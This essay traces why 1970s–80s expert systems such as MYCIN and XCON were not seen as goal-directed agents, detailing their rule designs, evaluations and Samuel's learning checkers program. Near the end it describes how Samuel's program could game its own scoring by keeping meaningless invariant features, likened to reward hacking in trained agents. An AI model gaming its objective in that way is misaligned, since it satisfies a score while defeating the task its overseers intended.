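# Why Expert Systems Were Not Seen as Goal-Directed Agents

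## The question and the rival explanations

Expert systems were computer programs that applied a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules, to one narrow task. They belonged to symbolic AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules that people write and can read. In the 1970s and 1980s they were the best-known AI programs in practical use, yet few people feared that they would come to pursue aims of their own. Systems that learn have since made that fear familiar. One explanation is that expert systems gave people no intuitive reason for it, because they did not learn and they failed when a case fell outside their rules. Other explanations attribute the lack of fear to the weakness of the programs, the remoteness of human-level AI, or the habits of the research field.

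### What an expert system was

The standard example of an expert system is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, by the program's builders, uses the term "expert system" for an AI program designed to solve complex problems at an expert level, reason in ways people can understand, and accommodate new knowledge. Such a program has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules of the form "if A and B are true, conclude C", known as production rules. The inference engine works out which rules apply and in what order. Because the two were separate, the builders could examine and edit the medical rules as data without rewriting the inference engine.

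The design followed a change in researchers' views of what intelligence requires. A history of AI in Communications of the ACM dates the change to the late 1960s and 1970s, when researchers turned from seeking powerful reasoning mechanisms to finding better ways to represent knowledge. According to MYCIN's builders, the phrase "expert system" came into general use only around 1975.

Expert systems peaked in the 1980s. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, counts eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in their titles at the first conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1980. Three years later the same conference had a category for expert systems, with 19 applications. Typical estimates put investment at about $1 billion in 1985. XCON, which configured minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, became an often-cited success. Buyers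 then found that the programs were brittle. They failed on cases their designers had not foreseen, usually without any sign that they had reached their limits. They also could not learn and were expensive to maintain. At a separate conference for deployed applications, the word "expert" appeared in six of 30 titles in 1989 and one of 17 in 1995.

### Having goals, seeming to have them, and being dangerous

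Whether an expert system had goals, whether people thought it had goals, and whether they thought it dangerous are separate questions, and their answers can easily differ. A chess player may say that the computer "wants" the queen without finding it threatening, and a medical program with no goals can still kill a patient through a bad rule. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats agency as distinct from mistakes and bugs.

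John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs or wants to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. On this view even a thermostat can have beliefs. This is no cause for alarm, because the ascription is a compact description of the thermostat's state and does not imply that it has a rival will.

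Seeing an expert system as an agent would take more, and how much more depends on the definition. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, notes that no definition is widely accepted. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls an agent anything that perceives and acts, which includes corporations and thermostats. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, require a system to be situated in an environment, to act without direct human intervention, and to do so flexibly, which includes taking the initiative. A thermostat is not flexible in this sense. MYCIN does not meet even the first condition, because it got its information from a user and gave its advice to a user, with no environment of its own to sense or change. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) note in teaching slides that MYCIN "does not operate on patients". Another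 set of slides, *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, makes an exception for some real-time expert systems, typically in process control, so the conclusion about MYCIN does not necessarily apply to every expert system.

### Two meanings of "goal-directed"

The literature on expert systems often uses the word "goal", which modern readers can easily misunderstand. MYCIN's builders wrote that their program mainly used "backward chaining, or a goal-directed control strategy". The phrase describes the order in which the program reasons. Suppose a program for garages has to decide whether a car needs a new battery. It looks for rules that conclude "replace the battery", finds one whose conditions are that the battery is flat and will not hold a charge, and asks the mechanic about each condition. Forward chaining instead starts from the known facts and draws whatever conclusions follow from them.

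The "goal" here is a question for the program to answer. The program does its job equally well whether the battery turns out to be faulty or fine, and nothing in the procedure favours one state of the car over another.

In discussions of AI risk, "goal-directed" means something else. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the subject, describes it as aiming to bring about some state of the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this sense, because it would set a different price if its customers responded differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not fit, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. Both examples come from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022), which builds a formal causal definition on the contrast. A goal-directed agent, then, is a system that selects its actions for their effects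 on the world and would act differently if those effects changed.

Backward chaining alone does not make a program an agent in this sense, and neither does a label in the code. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that programmers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then assumed the programs had achieved what the names described. He suggested renaming such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed it did what its old name described. The web note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reprints this suggestion.

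### The four features

The main explanation turns on four features that expert systems, on the usual account, lacked.

- **Learning from data.** A spam filter changes its behaviour as users mark messages as junk, and nobody writes the new behaviour down as a rule.
- **Choosing by predicted or experienced consequences.** A satellite navigator compares routes by how long each would take and picks the quickest.
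- **Acting over many steps in an environment.** A robot vacuum cleaner's every move changes where it is and what it meets next.
- **Working across many domains.** A general-purpose chatbot will help with a tax form, a recipe and a piece of code in the same afternoon.

People do not worry about a spam filter or a navigator, so the explanation has to concern the combination of properties more than any single one. Chan and colleagues similarly treat agency as a matter of degree that rises with four characteristics, particularly when these occur together: underspecification (the system gets a task without being told how to do it), directness of impact (no human stands between the system and the world), goal-directedness and long-term planning. Choosing by consequences corresponds roughly to their goal-directedness, and acting over many steps covers much of directness of impact and long-term planning.

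Their list doesn't include learning or breadth as separate items, but there is a case for counting learning. In the standard AI textbook, which Chan and colleagues quote, Russell and Norvig write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. An expert system with hand-written rules relied on its designers' and experts' knowledge for nearly everything.

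Two kinds of learning matter for what follows. In supervised learning, people give an algorithm labelled examples, such as messages marked "junk" or "not junk", and the algorithm produces a rule of its own for labelling new ones. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that bring more. Both need an objective function, a numerical score that the training process raises or lowers. For the spam filter it might be the average error over the training messages, which training pushes down. For reinforcement learning it is usually the expected value of

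r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now is worth 7.29 today. A system trained on such a sum can therefore come to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, and to an onlooker that looks a good deal like wanting something. The authors of a hand-written rule base had no such score to set. They wrote the conclusions in directly.

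### The main explanation

The main explanation makes two claims. The first is that expert systems lacked the four features, and the second is that these features are what make people feel that a machine is pursuing a goal. A program that asks questions, prints advice and goes wrong on an unfamiliar case looks like a reference book with gaps, while a program that finds a route to a high score its makers never thought of seems to be pursuing a goal. The first claim could be true and the second false, in which case people stayed calm for some other reason.

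McCarthy's paper gives a reason to take the psychological link seriously. McCarthy thought that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines of known structure but most useful for entities "whose structure is very incompletely known". Anyone who wanted to know why an expert system had reached a conclusion could read its rules. People mostly can't do that with a trained network, so they talk about what the system is "trying" to do instead.

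Harvey (2024) gives a version of the explanation, arguing that AI researchers have overwhelmingly framed their problems in the symbolic tradition and so have produced tools for people to use, without agency or motivations of their own. But Harvey extends this argument to present-day AI, including deep learning, and concludes that the robots "could not care less". If that is right, learning systems changed what people see in machines without giving the machines any motives. Burden and co-authors are closer to the basic explanation. They write that thinking about the dangers of advanced AI was extremely speculative until about 2000, and that deep learning in the 2010s then gave a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like.

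Some people did worry about machines before machines could learn. In 1951, Alan Turing told a Manchester audience that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, as Russell recounts in *If We Succeed*. Turing was speaking of machines that did not exist. The puzzle is why the programs people used at work did not bring such warnings to mind.

### Three rivals

*The programs were too weak to matter.* In a *New York Times* opinion piece, "How to Stop Superhuman A.I. Before It Stops Us", Russell (2019) wrote that badly chosen objectives had done little serious harm until recently only because AI "was not especially smart" and mostly stayed in the laboratory. This fits Russell's wider view that AI has always worked within a "standard model", in which people set an objective and the machine optimises it. If the old programs already followed that model, their weakness has to explain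 why they were not seen as goal-directed agents. Worry should then rise with capability, regardless of design. Brittleness could support either explanation, weakness or design, because a program that fails on unfamiliar cases is weak and also does not look as though it is pursuing anything.

*Human-level AI seemed too distant.* People may have agreed that a sufficiently advanced machine would be dangerous but thought it a problem for their grandchildren. McCarthy said in a 1977 interview that the necessary breakthroughs might take "five to 500 years". A forum post, *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks*, suggests that early researchers knew deep down how far off powerful AI was, whatever they said in public. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng was still making this argument in the 2010s, when he compared worry about AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell, in *Many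 Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that nobody would wait until 2068 to deal with an asteroid due in 2069. He may well be right that distance is a poor reason for calm, but it could still be why people were calm. If it was, people should have worried more when forecasts put human-level AI closer.

The same forum post raises another possibility, that the risks are counter-intuitive and the arguments took decades to work out. This is similar to the main explanation, since both concern intuition, but the two differ on whether a good enough book could have frightened people in 1985 about the machines that existed then.

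*Research culture discouraged the question.* McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had "always been on the border of respectability" and that its members were very defensive about the charge. Such researchers had reasons not to discuss machines with wills of their own. Russell observes that the question "What if we succeed?" seldom comes up in the AI literature, and he suspects that tribalism lay behind some researchers' dismissals of risk in the 2010s. According to Communications of the ACM, Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, remarked that nobody talked any more about replicating the full range of human intelligence. If culture was the cause, worry should be expressed in private, by outsiders and by people with little left to lose, well before it appears in journals.

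Research culture may also help explain why expert systems lacked the four features. Jennings and colleagues report that AI researchers put comparatively little effort into agents before the 1980s, because they studied learning, reasoning and vision separately and expected these to be easy to combine later. If this approach contributed to the missing features, the cultural and main explanations describe two stages of the same process.

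The four explanations lead to different expectations about particular cases:

| Case | Missing features | Weakness | Distance | Research culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feeble program learns by reward and scores in a way nobody intended | Unease | Amusement | Little reaction unless forecasts shorten | Unease in private, less in print |
| A rule-based program outperforms every specialist in its field | Calm about its aims | Alarm | Alarm only if forecasts shorten | Outsiders raise the alarm first |
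| A writer in the 1980s expects human-level AI within a few years | Still no fear that expert systems have aims | Fear only if the writer also thinks current programs powerful | More fear than among colleagues | Silence, if the writer works in the field |
| A researcher becomes worried later in life | Cites the behaviour of learning systems | Cites what the systems can do | Cites a shorter forecast | Cites the subject's new respectability |

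Weakness and missing features will be the hardest pair of explanations to separate, because the methods that brought learning also brought most of the new capability. Small trained programs can help, because a program that is only good at one game can still pursue a score in ways its designers never intended. The language people used in the 1980s is also useful evidence, since only the main explanation requires that they mostly did not see aims in expert systems. Weakness, distance and culture could each explain why people stayed calm about a program that they did think had aims, as they would about a hamster.

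## How MYCIN and XCON worked

The builders of MYCIN and XCON published sample rules, control procedures and trial results, so readers can check the claim that expert systems lacked the four features directly against these two programs. MYCIN used backward chaining, while XCON worked in the opposite direction, using forward chaining to get from a customer's order to a finished design. If both programs lack a feature, its absence is unlikely to be due to just one of these methods.

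### MYCIN's rules

Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes MYCIN at a stage when it had about 200 rules. By 1978 it had almost 500. The program could translate its rules from internal code into stilted but readable English. Here is one in paraphrase:

> If the organism's identity is uncertain, and it is gram-negative (as shown by a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

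The rules referred to 65 clinical parameters, such as the site of a culture or whether the patient had a fever. During a consultation the program recorded the values of these parameters for one patient and for that patient's cultures, organisms and drugs. Two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, did the reasoning. MONITOR checked the conditions of a rule one at a time. When a condition depended on a value not yet recorded, FINDOUT tried to get it, either by sending other rules to MONITOR or by asking the doctor.

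### From a goal to a question

Every consultation was an attempt to apply a single rule, which Shortliffe calls the goal rule. Its conditions are that some organism requires treatment and that the program has considered organisms that no culture has yet revealed. Its action is to list the drugs that might work and pick the best. At the start the record holds no organisms at all, so the program has to work backwards:

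1. *Does any organism require treatment?* One rule concludes that an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease.
2. *Are there any organisms?* The record is empty, so the program asks the doctor, who reports one.
3. *Is this organism significant?* Five rules bear on the matter. One of them concludes that an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
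4. *Where did the culture come from?* No rule concludes anything about the site of a culture, so the program asks the doctor.

If the doctor answers "blood", which is normally sterile, the organism is probably significant. It therefore probably requires treatment, so the first condition of the goal rule holds. The program checks every other condition the same way, and asks the doctor when it has no more rules to apply. For laboratory results, it asks first and uses rules only if the doctor does not know.

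The builders chose this method largely to make the conversation manageable. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that they wanted to avoid having to make a program understand ordinary English, and did not want to teach doctors a special language for entering facts. If the program asked the relevant questions itself, one-word answers would be enough.

The quality of the advice did not depend on this choice. The builders later wrote in *Major Lessons from This Work* that reasoning forward from the data would have been logically equivalent and performed equally well. MYCIN could even have checked the evidence for each of its 120 organisms in turn and reached the same diagnoses, although the consultation would have been unpleasant.

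Probably the clearest sign that MYCIN's goals were only questions to answer is that someone could replace its goal-directed procedure with a different one and get the same advice. A chess program could not be expected to make the same moves without the aim of winning. FINDOUT also gathered the evidence for and against a hypothesis instead of stopping at the first rule that succeeded. The doctor could type STOP at any question, and nothing in the rules favoured continuing.

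### Certainty factors

The 0.8 in the rule above is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that measures the support for a hypothesis. The program treats a hypothesis as correct at +1 and as effectively disproved at −1. A value of 0 means the evidence is either missing or evenly balanced.

Shortliffe gives a worked case. The laboratory is certain that the organism is gram-negative (1.0), fairly sure that it is rod-shaped (0.8) and less sure that it is aerobic (0.6). The program takes the lowest of the three as its confidence in the conditions together, and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

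0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of, say, 0.5, the program combines the two:

0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74

In MYCIN, each new piece of favourable evidence raised a conclusion's certainty factor by a fraction of its remaining distance from 1. The program treated a condition as false if its factor was 0.2 or less, mainly to spare the doctor questions that would hardly affect the answer.

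MYCIN's certainty factor was a score for how strongly the evidence pointed to a conclusion. MYCIN had no procedure for raising that score, and a result of 0.2 was as acceptable as 0.9, so the certainty factor was not an objective function, though it might resemble an early form of one.

The experts who supplied these numbers also considered the consequences of error. The builders admit in *Major Lessons from This Work* that a certainty factor combined the strength of the evidence with how harmful a mistake would be. When MYCIN recommended treating for *Streptococcus*, its figure reflected both the likelihood of that infection and the risk of leaving it untreated. Some rules did this openly. For example, once there was some evidence of the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, another rule could increase its weight because failing to treat it was so dangerous. In principle the builders would have kept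 likelihood and harm separate, but the infectious disease experts were unwilling or unable to be that precise. MYCIN therefore stored numbers that reflected doctors' concern for patients, but not the reasoning behind them.

### Choosing a drug

MYCIN came closest to choosing by consequences at the last step, when it picked the treatment. For each likely organism, it looked up a list of drugs and the probability that a Stanford Hospital sample of the organism would be sensitive to each drug in a laboratory test. For *Pseudomonas*, the probabilities were 0.96 for colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin, and 0.65 for carbenicillin. It treated drugs whose probabilities were within 0.05 of each other as almost equal. It then checked whether the patient was already taking one of them and how the experts had ranked them for general effectiveness. Finally, it screened out drugs that were unsafe for the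 patient and looked for a small set that would cover all the likely organisms.

MYCIN took some account of consequences, because its standard figures described what each drug does to bacteria. If the laboratory had tested the patient's own organism, or if the patient had already responded well or badly to a drug, MYCIN used that information instead. But the program finished once it had printed its advice. If a resistant strain had spread through the hospital, MYCIN would have gone on recommending the old drug until somebody entered new figures. MYCIN therefore counts as a goal-directed agent only to the extent that people kept its tables up to date.

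### The blinded evaluation

MYCIN performed well on its own narrow task. An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded evaluation, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult past cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. The researchers gave written summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

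Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, which they received in random order and in a standard format. The specialists did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. With eight judges and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
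|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. Only two ratings separate MYCIN from the best of them, which is too few to rank it first, and Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. The cases were also chosen to be hard, and the expert judges often disagreed. The result supports the conclusion that MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists did when both worked from the same written summary.

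MYCIN's ability in this one task is a problem for the view that expert systems seemed harmless because they performed poorly. But MYCIN was weak in another sense, because it had very little influence on the world. Its builders had meant to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its knowledge of infectious disease in 1978. People have little reason to fear a program that does well on ten case summaries and is then shelved, whatever its design.

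### What MYCIN did not represent

John McCarthy, who had earlier defended talk of machines' beliefs, gave the most careful account of MYCIN's limits in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He began by listing what the program could hold information about, including bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, and noted that "doctors, hospitals, illness and death are absent."

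McCarthy argued that MYCIN did not really represent even patients. It asked many questions about the current patient but never compared one patient's infection with another's. Shortliffe's description supports this, since a consultation could involve several cultures, organisms and drugs but only one patient. McCarthy concluded that it would be difficult to modify the program to learn from its experience, because it had no way to represent a series of cases.

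MYCIN's builders had wanted it to learn. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reprints their early list of requirements, which includes the ability to take in new knowledge, either by being told facts or from experience with large numbers of cases. MYCIN could be told new facts, but it did not learn from cases. Some research programs of the period revised their own rules, the best known being EURISKO, but MYCIN, which became the model for medical expert systems, did not.

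In the part of the lecture headed *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy pointed out that a program must be able to work out the effects of its own actions to plan intelligently. MYCIN's only actions were pieces of advice to a doctor. To plan fully, it would have needed to predict what the doctor would do with the advice, but it had no information about the doctor. It might at least have predicted the course of the treatment, but it did not. Nobody could ask it when the patient would be well enough to go home, or what might happen if the patient took penicillin. The one small exception Yu and colleagues list is that MYCIN could graph the expected level of certain antibiotics in the blood.

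McCarthy thought MYCIN could do without prediction because its field was so narrow. If some antibiotic had worked only in patients without a fever, MYCIN would have needed a plan to bring the fever down, check that it had gone and then give the drug. The doctors behind the rules had already considered the effects of each treatment, so the program could go straight from the findings to the recommendation. McCarthy added that expert systems in other fields did have to make plans.

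### The cholera patient

McCarthy used MYCIN to show what it meant to call expert systems brittle. If a doctor tells the program that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN "will cheerfully recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else". The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before the two weeks were up. McCarthy expected that a real doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea and look elsewhere for how to do it.

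MYCIN failed differently when the input was new to it. Researchers came to understand the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, so a doctor who typed in its name would get the reply "unrecognized response". That is a nuisance, but the doctor can see that the program can't handle the case. The cholera advice is more dangerous because it looks exactly like good advice. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe the same weakness in systems like MYCIN, whose explicit knowledge often does not include its own limits.

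The cause was the form of the rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes MYCIN's links between findings and diagnoses as a condensed form of underlying disease models that were not in the program. MYCIN's builders made the similar criticism that the program generally did not distinguish between the kinds of relationship a rule could express, such as a cause (streptomycin can make a patient deaf), a definition (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods) or a local coincidence. Because MYCIN treated deafness and rod shape as the same sort of entry, it had no basis for caring about either.

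MYCIN gave the cholera advice because it matched an organism to a list of drugs. It had not tried a range of treatments and discovered that this one scored well. The advice still resembles the behaviour that later made people uneasy about trained systems, because it would kill the bacteria, as the task literally required, but fail to save the patient. Anyone who asked why MYCIN gave this advice would find a missing rule, and the natural response was to add the rule.

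McCarthy asked several medical experts whether it would be all right to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with home computers. Some thought so, provided that someone kept it up to date with new tests, diagnoses and drugs. Others thought it was nowhere near ready for anything but experiments, because it could not detect when a case was beyond its abilities. Both groups were discussing bad advice, and McCarthy does not report anyone asking what goals the program might have.

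### XCON's match-and-fire cycle

MYCIN never went into routine use, so XCON is the better example of an expert system in practical use. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose from hundreds of components for its VAX-11/780 computer, and most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check that each order was complete and work out where every cabinet, circuit board and cable would go. Digital had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for the job.

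John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the McDermott who had mocked labels such as "GOAL") took on the problem in December 1978. In his papers he called the program R1. Polit (1984) uses Digital's internal name, XCON, in *R1 and Beyond*, and McDermott says in a footnote that the program was also called XCON in its first months.

McDermott (1980), in *R1*, explains the mechanism. The program had a working memory, which started out empty and filled up with descriptions of the components, the layout so far and the current subtask. It also had a permanent store of production rules. It then repeated a short cycle:

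1. *Match.* Find every rule whose conditions fit the current contents of working memory.
2. *Choose.* If several rules fit, pick one, preferring a rule for a special case to a more general rule.
3. *Fire.* Carry out the actions of the chosen rule, which usually change working memory, and begin again.

Take the subtask of assigning power supplies. A circuit module is in place in a cabinet, there is room beside it for a power supply, and the order does not include a spare one. One rule has exactly these conditions, together with the requirement that the voltage and frequency are known. It fires, finds a power supply of the right type and adds it to the order. Working memory has now changed. The first rule no longer fits, because a power supply is available, and a second rule does:

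> If the current subtask is assigning a power supply, a module is in a cabinet at a known position, there is space for a power supply for that position, and a power supply is available, then put the power supply in that space.

If the module is a kind that also needs a regulator, two narrower rules apply instead. One adds the regulator to the order, and the other installs both parts together. When none of the subtask's rules apply any more, a general rule closes the subtask and the program moves on.

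On 20 sample orders, averaging 88 components each, the program went through about 1,050 of these cycles per order and took about two and a half minutes. XCON therefore took many steps in a row, each shaping the next, but every step changed only a description in the computer's memory. Nothing happened in the factory until a technician used the finished diagrams to assemble the machine.

### Why XCON hardly searched

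McDermott had expected the program to work by trial and error. In the original plan, some rules would propose the next piece of the layout and others would accept or reject it. Each subtask would also have a rule to test whether its goal had been met. McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that neither the rejecting nor the testing proved necessary. When he and his colleagues rewrote the program in 1980, they deleted about 100 rules whose only function was to test whether a goal had been met.

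Two properties of the task made this possible. At each step, the information already in working memory was enough to determine an acceptable next move. The subtasks could also follow an order in which each decision affected only parts of the layout that were still undecided. Less experienced human configurers often had to undo earlier decisions because they worked in the wrong order or lost track of information they would need later.

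The one exception was the placement of some circuit boards, which had to go into a limited number of slots in a sequence as close as possible to an ideal one. No known method could guarantee a fit without trying alternatives. XCON first tried the ideal sequence. If that did not fit, it tried progressively less ideal ones, and if all of them failed, it added another box to the order and started again. It needed one attempt on 18 of the 20 sample orders and three on the other two. In this task XCON did produce a result, compare it with a requirement and try something else, but it was comparing one description with another.

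McDermott wrote that the names of the subtasks were "bare symbols with no associated descriptions". The program had a rule for what to do when its current subtask was assigning a power supply, but no information about what a power supply was for. It could hardly be said to aim at an outcome, since it applied matching rules until none were left.

The missing goal tests are not a full explanation, though, because a trained network can also go straight from a situation to an action without checking whether it has reached a goal, and people still describe such networks as trying to win. XCON differs from them more in where its responses came from. McDermott and Digital's experts worked out the right move for each situation and wrote it down, whereas nobody writes a trained network's responses, which training selects because they raise a score.

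In the summer of 1980, a manager told McDermott that XCON was less helpful than it might be. About a fifth of incoming orders lacked a necessary part, and XCON always added it. Digital had asked for exactly this, but the assembly plant built what it could from the original order and contacted the customer about the rest. The complaint shocked McDermott, and with less than a month's work he and two colleagues gave XCON a second pass that left out the incomplete parts. The manager saw XCON as an inconvenient tool and McDermott thought its specification was incorrect, though a program that kept adding items to customers' orders could have been described as having its own agenda.

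### The labour of writing rules

XCON improved only when people revised it. McDermott built a prototype of about 250 rules from a few days of instruction and two manuals, and in April 1979 it could configure simple orders. He thought it had about half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September it had about 750 rules, because handling special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

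McDermott refined XCON by giving it orders to configure, showing the results to people who did the job, and asking what they would have done differently and how they would have known to do it. Often he could then copy the faulty rule and add a condition to the copy. Early on, the experts assured him that they had told him everything relevant, but then they looked at the program's output and asked how it could have done that. Many of the missing conditions seemed obvious once the experts had explained them.

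This loosely resembles training, in that the system processed orders, made errors and was corrected. But a person made the corrections, a job that a learning algorithm would later do. That person understood each correction, named it and could remove it. McDermott regretted this arrangement because adding rules one at a time, "given our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn", tended to produce a tangle that was hard for the next maintainer to read.

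In October and November 1979, Digital tested the program on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts examined the results, spending a full day on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. All but two concerned details finer than those human configurers normally worked out. Digital began using XCON in January 1980. In April, McDermott reported that experts had checked more than 300 further orders and rejected only nine.

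The record then got worse. Between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The problems fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, data-entry errors, and false alarms. The first three groups were real faults in the rules or the component data, so such faults affected about a quarter of all orders. Many people at Digital had expected at least 90% of configurations to be correct by then and found this disturbing. McDermott attributed the problems to inexperience, since the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

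By the end of 1980 Digital had 12 people looking after XCON, five of them to maintain and extend the rules. The rewrite had reduced the rules to about 500, but new abilities and corrections had brought them back up to about 850. *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a university lecture page, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and saved an estimated $25 million a year, but that keeping it working required expensive rewriting.

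XCON had many rules, and they were narrowly specialised. In the 20 sample runs, about a third of them fired on every order and another third never fired. The unused rules were there for unusual orders that someone had foreseen. If an unusual order came in that nobody had foreseen, no rule would cover it. This is the same brittleness as in the cholera case, though the result here was a badly planned computer rather than a patient's death.

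McDermott worried that Digital would expect too much of XCON. Some of its supporters thought of it as an ordinary program, which should be free of bugs once finished. He wanted them to think of it as an expert, which would go through an apprenticeship and always make some mistakes. "When experts are finished, on the other hand," he said, "they're dead." He wondered whether a large corporation would be emotionally ready to give responsibility to a program it knew was fallible. Even when he compared XCON to a person, he was concerned with the human tendency to make mistakes.

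### What the designs leave open

The designs support most of the first claim in the main explanation. Neither program learned, and neither worked outside its field. MYCIN's builders removed its medical knowledge and reused the rest, under the name EMYCIN, for other problems in medicine and engineering, but people had to write a new set of rules for each. EMYCIN also suited problems in which the program interpreted a single snapshot of data, and its builders abandoned it for some tasks that needed tighter control over a sequence of steps. Neither MYCIN nor XCON chose actions by their consequences or acted over many steps in any full sense, but there were traces of both in MYCIN's drug tables and XCON's rearranging of circuit boards.

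The people who used these programs mostly did not see the design, so their impressions need separate consideration. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes engineers who help experts build a system and other people who then use it for advice. A doctor at the terminal would have seen a series of pointed questions, after which the program displayed "My therapy recommendation will be based on" and a list of suspected organisms. It referred to itself as "I". Shortliffe, who knew exactly how it worked, paraphrased its reasoning in the first person, ending with "I guess I'll have to ask the user". McCarthy called it "very stubborn about new bacteria". On the surface, then, MYCIN had some features of a character with a purpose.

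MYCIN's builders had noticed that doctors seemed to prefer a tool to an "all-knowing" machine that issued conclusions without justifying them. So they let doctors type WHY whenever MYCIN asked a question and get an explanation from the rules. If doctors then saw MYCIN as a tool, this may have been partly because it lacked the four features and partly because its builders had designed it to look like a tool. We need evidence of what people said and wrote about such programs at the time to separate these two causes, because the rules alone are not enough.

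## Earlier programs that learned, planned or changed themselves

MYCIN and XCON had too few of the four features to show how people would have reacted to systems with more of them. Between the 1950s and the early 1990s, researchers built other systems that did have more: a checkers player that learned, a robot that planned, a program that rewrote its own rules, and software agents that ran commands on real computers. If the main explanation is right, these systems should have worried people more than MYCIN did.

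### Samuel's checkers player

Arthur Samuel of IBM taught a computer to play checkers in his spare time. His first learning version was ready in 1955 and appeared on television in February 1956, and he described the work in a 1959 paper. To choose a move, the program looked ahead at least three moves, counting both players' moves, and further if a capture was pending. It scored the resulting positions and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program.

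The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f compared the two sides on one aspect of the position, such as how freely their pieces could move, and each w set how much that aspect counted. Samuel supplied 38 candidate measures. The program selected 16 of them at a time and set their weights, including whether each weight was positive or negative.

The program learned the weights by comparing its estimates with later ones. If the sum gave a position 4 points, but a search from the position after the program's move and its opponent's reply gave 7, the first estimate was probably too low. That was evidence for giving more weight to the measures that had counted in the program's favour. A result of 1 would have been evidence for giving them less weight. Over many games, these corrections brought the quick estimate closer to what a deeper search would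 find. Researchers in reinforcement learning later developed the same idea under the name temporal-difference learning.

For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. After Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, because Alpha was presumably on the wrong track. Alpha played its first seven games extremely poorly, but after 28 games it was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player". Samuel wrote that 8 to 10 hours of machine play could produce a better player than the person who wrote the program.

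Samuel set the program's aim himself by fixing the piece-advantage term, which he described as, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play "give-away" checkers and become better and better at losing its pieces. In a footnote, Samuel also noted that a program free to choose all its own measures might keep only those that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Its estimates would then agree perfectly with one another but would not show who was winning. The compulsory piece-advantage term prevented this failure, which resembles the reward hacking that researchers later found in trained agents.

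A separate version simply memorised positions and their scores, eventually storing about 53,000. It had trouble finishing games. With two kings against one, nearly every move led to a position that counted as a win, so the scores did not favour moves that brought the win closer. Samuel fixed this by reducing a position's score slightly for each move needed to reach it, much as a discount factor does. The program then chose moves that won sooner when it was ahead and delayed a loss when it was behind.

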